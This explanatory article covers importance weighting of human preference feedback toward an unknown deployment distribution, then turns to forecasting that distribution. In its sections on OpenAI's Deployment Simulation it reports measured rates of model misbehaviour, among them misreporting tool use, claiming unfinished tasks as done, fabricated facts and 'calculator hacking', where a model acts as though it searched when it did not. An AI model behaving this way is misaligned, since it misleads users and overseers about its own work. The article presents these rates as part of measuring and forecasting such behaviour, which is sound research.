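# Importance weighting of human feedback toward an unknown future deployment distribution

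## What is importance weighting of human feedback?

Importance weighting is a statistical method for learning from a collection of examples that differs in make-up from the cases that matter. It gives more weight to kinds of examples that will be more common later than they are in the collection, and less to kinds that will be rarer. Survey researchers do something similar when a sample has too many pensioners and too few students. They give each student's answer extra weight so that the weighted sample resembles the population.

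Developers of large language models face a similar mismatch. After a model has learned to continue text, they train it further on human feedback, much of it judgements about which of two answers is better. Those judgements come from one mix of prompts and answers, the feedback distribution. The mix after release, the deployment distribution, is different, and nobody can fully foresee it. Importance weighting multiplies each judgement's influence on training by an importance weight, or density ratio, which is the probability of such an example in deployment divided by its probability in the feedback data. For example, a judgement gets a weight of three if examples of its kind will be three times as common in deployment as in the feedback data.

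### Preference comparisons and their losses

The basic unit of this feedback is the preference comparison, which consists of a prompt $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a judgement $b$ of which response is better. Most methods turn comparisons into something trainable with a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

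$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

A reward model is a network, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, which developers fit to the comparisons. If $y_w$ is the response that the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected, the loss on one comparison is

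$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This loss is close to zero when the preferred response has a much higher reward, and it grows steadily as the reward model becomes more confident in the wrong ranking. The second stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy, which is the language model viewed as a distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy learns to produce responses with high rewards, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps it near a starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

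Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), whose method goes by the initials DPO. The penalised problem has an exact solution: the best policy takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning that equation round expresses the reward in terms of the best policy:

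$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

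The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that real networks cannot. The consequences of this limitation bear directly on weighting.

### Prompt shift, response shift and judgement shift

The probability of a whole comparison splits into three factors:

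$$p(x, y_1, y_2, b) = p(x)\; p(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\; p(b \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, proposed a weighted form of DPO for cases where any or all of the three change between feedback and deployment.

Prompt shift is a change in the first factor, what people ask. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) studies one such shift by training on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles, with the same annotators judging both. Response shift is a change in the answers to the same prompts. It happens when developers generate responses with a different model, and during RLHF, as the policy's answers drift away from those the reward model was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward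 Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) addresses the RLHF case. Judgement shift is a change in which response people prefer when the prompt and the two responses stay the same. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) lists region, demographics, linguistic patterns and evolving cultural trends among the causes.

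These shifts measurably reduce the accuracy of learned rewards. Lin and colleagues compared separately trained reward models with the reward implicit in a DPO policy, using models of two and seven billion parameters. On new data from the training source, the two were about equally accurate, with the separate model ahead in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, both were less accurate, and the separate model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, by 3% on average and 7% at most. The developer's choice of loss therefore affects how much error there is to correct.

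### Why the weights work

Write $z$ for a whole comparison $(x, y_1, y_2, b)$. A developer would like to minimise the average loss over the deployment distribution and has examples only from the feedback distribution. Multiplying and dividing by the feedback probability connects the two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{dep}}[\ell(z)] = \sum_z p_{\text{dep}}(z)\,\ell(z) = \sum_z p_{\text{fb}}(z)\,\frac{p_{\text{dep}}(z)}{p_{\text{fb}}(z)}\,\ell(z) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{fb}}[w(z)\,\ell(z)]$$

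The fraction in the middle is the importance weight $w(z)$. With $n$ collected comparisons, the weighted average $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w(z_i)\,\ell(z_i)$ is an unbiased estimate of any fixed model's deployment loss if the weights are correct. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the same derivation and note that practitioners either multiply the loss by the weight or resample the data, so that an example with a weight of 3 appears six times as often as one with a weight of 0.5.

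The division is valid only if $p_{\text{fb}}(z)$ is above zero wherever $p_{\text{dep}}(z)$ is, which is called the overlap condition. If tax law comes up in deployment but nobody collected a comparison about it, the weighted sum leaves tax law out, and no weighting of the existing comparisons can fix that. The reverse is not required. Feedback on prompts that will never occur in deployment does no harm, because its weight is zero, which amounts to throwing it away, as Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues (2021) observe in *Stratified Learning*. Near-failures of overlap also cause problems. A kind of prompt that makes up 1% of feedback and 60% of deployment has a weight of 60, so a handful of examples dominates the average and makes it noisy.

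The weight factors in the same way as the distribution:

$$w(z) = \frac{p_{\text{dep}}(x)}{p_{\text{fb}}(x)} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{dep}}(y_1,y_2 \mid x)}{p_{\text{fb}}(y_1,y_2 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{dep}}(b \mid x,y_1,y_2)}{p_{\text{fb}}(b \mid x,y_1,y_2)}$$

Much of the theory assumes that the last ratio is one, meaning that people after release would judge the same prompt and pair of responses as the annotators did. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the covariates are the inputs to the prediction, here the prompt and the two responses. The assumption allows prompt shift and response shift but not judgement shift. Under covariate shift the weights depend only on prompts and responses, so a developer can estimate them from examples of what people will ask and what the model will answer, without collecting new judgements. The identity holds without this assumption. Lodkaew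 and colleagues keep all three ratios in one weight, which requires a small set of comparisons, including judgements, from the deployment distribution.

### An example with long and short answers

Length is a convenient example because it affects which responses people prefer. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), a response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time, although 9% of users prefer shorter ones. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length influenced participants' ratings more than any other feature, but it had less influence on participants who had asked for shorter answers more often than longer ones in their other conversations.

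Suppose 80% of the feedback is about casual chat and 20% is about coding, but deployment will be 40% chat and 60% coding. Chat users prefer the longer of two answers 70% of the time and coders 30%, both before and after release. Each chat comparison gets a weight of 0.40/0.80 = 0.5, and each coding comparison gets a weight of 0.60/0.20 = 3.

Take first a very crude reward model, whose only input is length. It awards $\theta$ points for being the longer answer and looks at nothing else, so it predicts that the longer answer wins with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ on every prompt. If the longer answer wins a share $q$ of the comparisons, the average loss is $-q\log\sigma(\theta) - (1-q)\log(1-\sigma(\theta))$, and it is lowest where $\sigma(\theta) = q$. Without weights,

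$$q = 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

and $\theta$ comes out at about +0.49. With weights,

$$q = 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 3 \times 0.3 = 0.46$$

and $\theta$ is about −0.16. The sign has flipped. A policy trained on the first reward would learn to pad its answers, and one trained on the second would learn to trim them.

Now give the reward model the prompt type as well, and let it award $\theta_{\text{chat}}$ points for length in chat and $\theta_{\text{code}}$ in coding. The total loss falls into two separate pieces, one for each type of prompt, and each piece has its own parameter. A weight multiplies its piece by a positive constant, which makes the curve steeper or shallower and leaves its lowest point where it was. The fit is $\theta_{\text{chat}} \approx +0.85$ and $\theta_{\text{code}} \approx -0.85$ with weights or without. (It would not be enough to give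 coding prompts a flat bonus. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the bonus would cancel in the difference. The prompt has to be able to change what length is worth.)

| Reward model | Predicted chance that the longer answer wins | Deployment comparisons it ranks correctly | Average loss in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only, no weights | 62% | 46% | 0.742 |
| Length only, weighted | 46% | 54% | 0.690 |
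| Length and prompt type, with or without weights | 70% in chat, 30% in coding | 70% | 0.611 |

A model that always answered 50% would have a loss of 0.693. In deployment, the unweighted crude model does worse than that, and the weighted one does only slightly better. Weighting found the best crude model, but adding one more input helped far more. The weighted crude model ranks 70% of coding comparisons correctly but only 30% of chat comparisons, so weighting shifted most of the errors from coders to chat users.

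Evidence from real reward models supports this. They learn to treat length as a proxy for quality because longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference datasets. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes an experiment by Bu and colleagues with two remedies, one that balanced the lengths in the data and one that separated length from the rest of the reward. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators wanted the longer answer. Correcting for length in the same way on every prompt therefore causes errors on some of them, as does favoring length on every prompt.

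In the example, the covariate-shift assumption fails if the developer considers only length, because the longer answer wins 62% of the time in feedback and 46% in deployment, even though people's preferences have not changed. The assumption holds once the input includes prompt type. The weights must therefore depend on prompt type even when the reward model ignores it. Autenrieth and colleagues express this requirement in causal terms as the absence of unobserved confounders, which are hidden variables that influence both which examples enter the data and what label they receive.

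### When the model is good enough to do without

A statistical model is well specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true probabilities, and misspecified otherwise. In the example, the model with length and prompt type is well specified, and the model with length alone is misspecified. Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) that whether weighting helps depends on this distinction. As the sample grows, the best weight for a misspecified model is the density ratio. For a well-specified model, the best weight is the same for every example, which is ordinary unweighted fitting. With samples of moderate size, the best choice lies between the two, and Shimodaira derived a criterion for selecting it from the data.

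Byrd and Lipton illustrate the misspecified case with a straight line fitted to data from a higher-order polynomial. The line must be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. Tian (2024) gives a short proof of the well-specified case in *Lecture 3*. For any input, the true probabilities have the lowest expected log loss, because any other prediction's expected loss is higher by the KL divergence from the true probabilities to that prediction, which is never negative. If one setting of the parameters gives the true probabilities for every input, it is the best at each input and therefore the best on average over any mix of inputs.

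Shimodaira's result holds in the limit of unlimited data and compares weighted methods only with one another. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) removed both limitations in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They proved that, for a broad family of well-specified models and a large enough finite sample, no method improves on the worst-case error of unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor. Their worked examples include logistic regression, and a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of features is logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. Their theorem for unweighted fitting doesn't require an upper limit on the density ratio, while their guarantee for weighted fitting does.

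The shift can increase error even when the model is well specified. The error in Ge and colleagues' theorem is proportional to $\text{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T \mathcal{I}_S^{-1})/n$. Here $\mathcal{I}_T$ and $\mathcal{I}_S$ are the Fisher information matrices for the deployment mix and the feedback mix, which measure how precisely data determine each parameter. The error is large when deployment depends heavily on parameters that the feedback contains little information about. In the length example, the trace is 0.4/0.8 + 0.6/0.2 = 3.5, against 2 if the feedback had matched deployment. The shift therefore makes the excess loss about 75% larger for the same number of comparisons. More coding comparisons would reduce this extra loss, but weighting cannot, because it leaves the estimates in this model unchanged.

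For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues agree with Shimodaira, and prove that in some cases weighted fitting arrives at the best model for deployment while unweighted fitting never does, however much data it has. Very flexible models can have this problem too. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) noticed that most of the theoretical results suggesting otherwise had assumed a well-specified model. They studied kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit curves of almost any shape, and allowed the truth to lie outside the class of functions it can represent, as a function with a sudden jump lies outside a class of smooth ones. The method then converges to the nearest function in its class, and which function is nearest depends on the weights. Extra flexibility shrinks the distance between the truth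 and the nearest available function, so the need for weights fades gradually as models grow more capable.

DPO can fail more severely, by favouring a worse response because of which pairs were compared most often. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO finds the reward nearest to the true one among those its policy can express, and that the number of comparisons collected for each pair determines how distance is measured. Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable number $\theta$, which gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. No value of $\theta$ can rank B first, A second and C third. If the great majority of comparisons are between A and C, training raises $\theta$ because A is better than C. The policy then favours A over the better response B, and its average reward is lower than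 before training. If most comparisons are between A and B instead, $\theta$ falls and B ranks first. The results differ even though people's tastes are the same in both cases and the data are unlimited. Importance weights change how much each pair counts, so they can correct this error or cause it. If pairs of A and C dominated the deployment distribution, the correct weights would make the policy favour A over B.

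These researchers disagree about whether real reward models and policies are close enough to well specified. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so expressive that the assumption approximately holds. Gopalan and colleagues argue that a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible pairs of prompt and response, so the true reward will typically lie outside what it can express. The parameter count alone is weak evidence, since human preferences presumably have enough structure that a model doesn't need a separate parameter for every pair. Missing inputs are a stronger reason for doubt. A reward model that receives no information about who is asking, or for what purpose, has the same problem as the model whose only input was length, and extra parameters do not help. A developer who can identify the relevant groups in order to weight them could often give the model the same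 information instead, and the arithmetic in the example suggests this would be a better use of it. Weighting is most useful where that is impossible, for instance when the developer knows the annotators' backgrounds but will not know the users'.

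## How well can the deployment distribution be predicted?

The numerator of every importance weight is the probability of an example in deployment. A developer has to estimate this probability before deployment begins, which in practice means using existing data. The main candidates are logs of what people asked the previous model, public collections of conversations, and published statistics on how people use chatbots.

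### What can stand in for future use

A developer's own recent logs are the closest match to the deployment distribution because they contain real prompts in roughly their real proportions, but they still have gaps. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used ChatGPT logs to forecast how new OpenAI models would behave. They used only conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, the enterprise product, the coding agent Codex, and the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. They also dropped every conversation with an attached file because of technical limits. People who ask about a contract or a medical report often attach it, so this omission alone could exclude much consequential use.

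Outside researchers cannot see such logs and rely on public ones. The best known is WildChat, which contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses a sample of WildChat in which about 67% of conversations had two user messages or fewer, and 3% were a single greeting. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) likewise describes public datasets as skewed toward casual use.

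Prompts that developers write by hand are a poor substitute for either. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or tests. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the transcripts from real use.

Usage statistics cover far more people, but they give only each topic's share of use, not the prompts themselves. A developer can use them to set one weight per topic, such as coding or health, but has to assume that the mix of questions within each topic stays the same. The weight also depends on how the topic is defined. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in panel of US adults, finds that health is the main subject of 10% of conversations. The figure is 22% when a classifier checks every conversation for health content, including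 emotional support. If the feedback data use one definition and the usage statistics use the other, the weight for health will be wrong by a factor of about two.

### How fast the mix of uses changes

The longest public series comes from OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers July 2024 to September 2026. A language model sorts a million messages a month from adults on individual ChatGPT plans. Rijo (2026) examined the underlying files in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. The last column below is the newer share divided by the older one, which is the importance weight each kind of request would need if the feedback matched use in July 2024 and deployment matched use in September 2026.

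| Share of requests | July 2024 | September 2026 | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% | 0.63 |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% | 1.08 |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% | 0.34 |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% | 4.4 |
| Work-related, any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% | 0.62 |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% | 3.0 |

These are large changes for 26 months, and the mix of users changed as well as their requests. The share of requests from users with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8%, and the share from 18- to 24-year-olds fell from 39.3% to 30.6%. Feedback that matched ChatGPT's use in mid-2024 would now give technical prompts nearly three times as much influence as their current share warrants.

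But that conclusion holds only for consumer chat. The series excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, and OpenAI noted in its update for the first quarter of 2026 that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from chat. A model that serves both products may well face more programming than its predecessor did, in which case a weight of 0.34 could reduce the influence of technical prompts when it should be increased.

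The figures also depend on the version of the data. In an earlier series, summarised in UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, information-seeking grew from 14% of messages to 24% by June 2025. In the new series it is about 20% in September 2026, and Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, notes that the increase is smaller than in earlier data. The earlier research also put non-work use above 70% by June 2025, but more than a year later the new series puts it at 68%. According to Rijo, the classifier's written instructions have not changed, so the cause is presumably the sample or the model that applies them. A developer who relied on the wrong version would misjudge some weights by about a fifth.

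Some of the variation is seasonal. In the Rutgers panel, questions about schoolwork rise in late August, dip at Thanksgiving, fall by half over the winter break and decline again in summer. A developer who samples logs in late December for a model due out in March will have too few students in the sample. This shift is easy to anticipate because the school calendar repeats. Changes in political interest are harder to anticipate because they follow the news.

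### How Deployment Simulation works

Topic shares show that use changes over two years, but a developer usually needs to forecast only as far as the next release. The most direct evidence on that comes from Deployment Simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. Draw conversations at random from the previous model's recent traffic. Cut each one off after a user message, keeping everything before it.
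2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over these responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each known kind of misbehaviour, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real traffic and compare.

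If $h$ is the conversation so far, $D_{\text{old}}$ the previous model's traffic and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ the new model, the forecast for misbehaviour $c$ is

$$\hat r_c = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_{\text{old}}}\big[f_c(h)\big], \qquad f_c(h) = P_{y \sim \pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid h)}\big(y \text{ shows misbehaviour } c\big)$$

The method therefore handles response shift by generating new responses, which need no weights. For prompt shift, it assumes that people will keep asking what they asked last time. In most long conversations, $h$ also includes several of the old model's answers, and the conversation might have gone differently with the new model.

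Williams and colleagues applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 11 categories of harmful content, such as harassment or extremism, and nine categories of conduct, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts in March 2026, improved the simulation after the model came out, and registered new forecasts in April before looking at the real rates.

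### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this ordering right will correlate strongly with the outcome. Across the 20 categories with published rates for GPT-5.4, the logarithmic correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that every rate will stay the same as under GPT-5.2. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

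Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this "same rate as last time" baseline in a formal test, which scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. The simulation was better in 11 of 20 categories, but it was again no better on average (p = 0.66). Its accuracy varied by category. The rate at which the model misreported its use of tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 responses, close to the simulation's prediction of 198. The rate of fabricated facts rose from 268 to 322, but the simulation had predicted 127.

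The simulation predicted which way a rate would move better than OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Among the harmful-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six failures were for extremism, where they elicited no violations from any model and so could not predict a change in either direction. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16 of 27.

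The simulation also estimated the rate more accurately than the "same rate" baseline in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, which matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model. But these categories can only be identified after release, and singling them out favours the simulation because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on them. Among the 9 categories that changed little, the simulation was more accurate in only 3.

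Williams and colleagues did not use their logs to weight any training data, and accurate forecasts of misbehaviour are weaker evidence about the prompt mix than they might seem, because the chance of misbehaviour $f_c(h)$ is close to zero for nearly every prompt. Even fabricated facts, the most common category for GPT-5.4, appeared in only 0.32% of responses. Suppose that writing requests never triggered any of the 20 misbehaviours, and that writing fell from 34% to 21% of use while everything else kept its proportions. The misbehaviour rates would all rise by about a fifth, which is well within the usual forecast error, but the correct weight for writing would drop to 0.63. A developer could therefore forecast misbehaviour quite well from logs that would give poor weights for ordinary feedback. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000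 messages.

### Separating changed prompts from an unrealistic test environment

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been much closer.

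A forecast can fail because people asked different things after release, or because the simulated conditions differed from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on prompts from its own deployment. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's old prompts, which is the forecast, and $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for the rate when it answers its own. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

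$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_{\text{real}}} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{changed prompts}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r_{\text{real}}}}_{\text{test environment}}$$

In the first ratio, the model and test environment are the same and only the prompts differ. In the second, the model and prompts are the same, so any gap must come from the environment or, for the rarest categories, from chance. The two errors can also partly cancel if they point in opposite directions.

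The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was an ordinary engineering problem. They had generated the simulated responses with different software from the live product's, and have since fixed this. Tools are harder to simulate, because a web search returns different pages a month later and an unreleased model can't safely be tested on live files and accounts.

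To reduce environment error, OpenAI has a second language model simulate the tools' replies. It tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees, giving the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to online services. A judge model was then shown pairs of real and simulated sessions and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the second model lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, where 50% would be chance. Environment error therefore looks fixable, and OpenAI expects it to be easier to reduce than error from changed prompts.

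Importance weights can correct a wrong mix of prompts but not a badly simulated browser, so only the prompt ratio matters for importance weighting. The largest error, a factor of 2.5, is encouraging, but the forecast reached only six to fifteen weeks ahead. The GPT-5.2 conversations dated from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, and the GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March.

A shorter sampling window might have improved the forecast further. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long stretch of traffic to get broad coverage and even out seasonal effects. They later measured how much misbehaviour rates varied from week to week while the same model was in service. In the median category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next, although the reverse was true for the categories with the largest changes. If changing prompts cause the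 weekly variation, the last few weeks before a release resemble the new deployment most closely, and a developer should sample only those weeks or give them more weight. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during the weeks they studied.

### Old public conversations as a substitute

Conversations from 2023 and 2024 are still somewhat useful for predicting how newer models will behave, though less so than recent traffic. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer prompts from 100,000 WildChat conversations from those years. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. Predictions from WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

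Prompts that were two or three years old and came from a different group of users thus increased the average error by only about 40%. The results fit two explanations. A rough target sample may be good enough, or how often a model misbehaves in ordinary chat may depend much more on the model than on the exact mix of prompts. In the second case, reweighting the prompts would also have little effect.

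The substitute failed for agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps with tools. Sheahan and Carroll singled out six categories that depend on such work, including misreporting tool use and claiming to have completed a task, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. They also report an average error of 3.6 times across all the misbehaviour categories, and a few very large errors probably account for much of that average. Because these six categories involve tools, the simulated environment may also be partly responsible. But Sheahan and Carroll favour the explanation that short chats from 2023 contain hardly any of the situations in which such failures arise. Weighting the chats cannot correct this lack of overlap with deployment.

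Recent logs can have the same problem when a new product appears. The releases Williams and colleagues studied included no step change in what models can do, and they warn against reading their results as evidence that the method would keep working after one. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, which *Introducing dots* describes as always-on agents that can work on their own. Logs of people typing questions into ChatGPT contain no examples of a model deciding what to do next in someone's inbox without being prompted.

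### How a release changes what people ask

A developer's own choices affect the future mix of prompts, because people use a model more for things it has become good at. According to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, media requests reached 7.8% of messages after the release of the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. These requests had been rising all year, so the release probably explains only part of the increase.

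Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this feedback loop a mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, for instance, and the higher rate makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. The quantity to minimise is then the performative risk,

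$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

in which $\theta$ appears twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution. The correct importance weight becomes $p_{\mathcal{D}(\theta)}(z)/p_{\text{fb}}(z)$, so it depends on the very model that the weights are helping to train.

Suppose a developer weights feedback as though coding will make up a share $s$ of use. More weight on coding makes the model better at it, which attracts programmers, so the actual share is $0.2 + 0.5s$. A developer who plans for 20% gets 30%. Retraining for 30% produces 35%, the next round produces 37.5%, and the share eventually settles at 40%, where the plan matches the outcome. If users responded more strongly, with a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 0.5, the share would go from 20% to 50% to 95%, and almost all of the model's users would be programmers.

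Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that results from deploying it, like the model at 40%. They proved that repeated retraining converges to such a point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with curvature everywhere) and if small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. The losses of large neural networks are not convex, so the theorem does not guarantee that retraining a language model will converge.

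A stable model is also not necessarily the best one. In one of their examples, a model predicts a coin toss, and the coin's bias depends partly on the prediction. The feature $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$. The stable choice is $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, and the choice with the lowest risk is $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, these are 0.25 and 0.33. The stable model predicts the probabilities exactly and has an expected squared error of 0.188. The lowest-risk model has an error of 0.183, because its exaggerated predictions make the coin more biased and so easier to predict. A developer who minimised performative risk would have a similar incentive to steer users toward requests that are easy for the model, even if they came with different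 ones.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, counts chatbots and AI assistants among performative systems and asks what happens when their influence is strong. The analysis assumes that some part of the outcome, $f^*(x)$, does not depend on the model, as a video's quality does not depend on a platform's prediction of how long people will watch it. The average outcome is $\alpha f^*(x) + \beta f(x)$, where $f$ is the deployed model's prediction and $\beta$ is the strength of its influence. Refitting by least squares, with a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions, gives

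$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

This converges to a multiple of $f^*$ whenever $|\beta| < 1 + \delta$. If $\alpha > 0$, a large enough penalty therefore stabilises retraining no matter how strong the influence is.

In Hardt's model, deployment can make almost any change to how often each input occurs without affecting the result, for the same reason that weights made no difference to the model of length and prompt type. But the proof requires every input to keep some probability, so it does not cover a release that creates an entirely new use.

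For new uses, a developer has to wait for real conversations and then find the ones that went wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used reasoning models to search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. The conversations they flagged were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. Such conversations can supply feedback on prompts that no forecast included, but a sample chosen this way contains too many failures to represent ordinary use, so it would need weights too.

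## How are the weights estimated, and when do the estimates fail?

A sample of recent user prompts does not include the probabilities that an importance weight requires, so a developer has to estimate the weights by comparing this target sample with the feedback data. For a few broad topics, such as chat and coding in the earlier example, counting the prompts in each is enough. Counting fails for individual prompts because hardly any prompt appears twice. Estimation methods therefore pool information across similar prompts, usually after an embedding model has turned each prompt into a list of numbers.

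The part of the weight that depends on responses can be easier to estimate. A language model assigns a probability to every response, so a developer who still has the old and new models can compute this part directly.

### Dividing one density estimate by another

The obvious way to estimate the weights is to estimate the feedback and deployment distributions separately, then divide deployment by feedback. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, warn that the division magnifies errors. Suppose a kind of prompt makes up 1% of deployment and 0.1% of feedback, so its weight should be 10. Estimating the feedback share as 0.05% is an error of only 0.05 percentage points, but it doubles the weight to 20.

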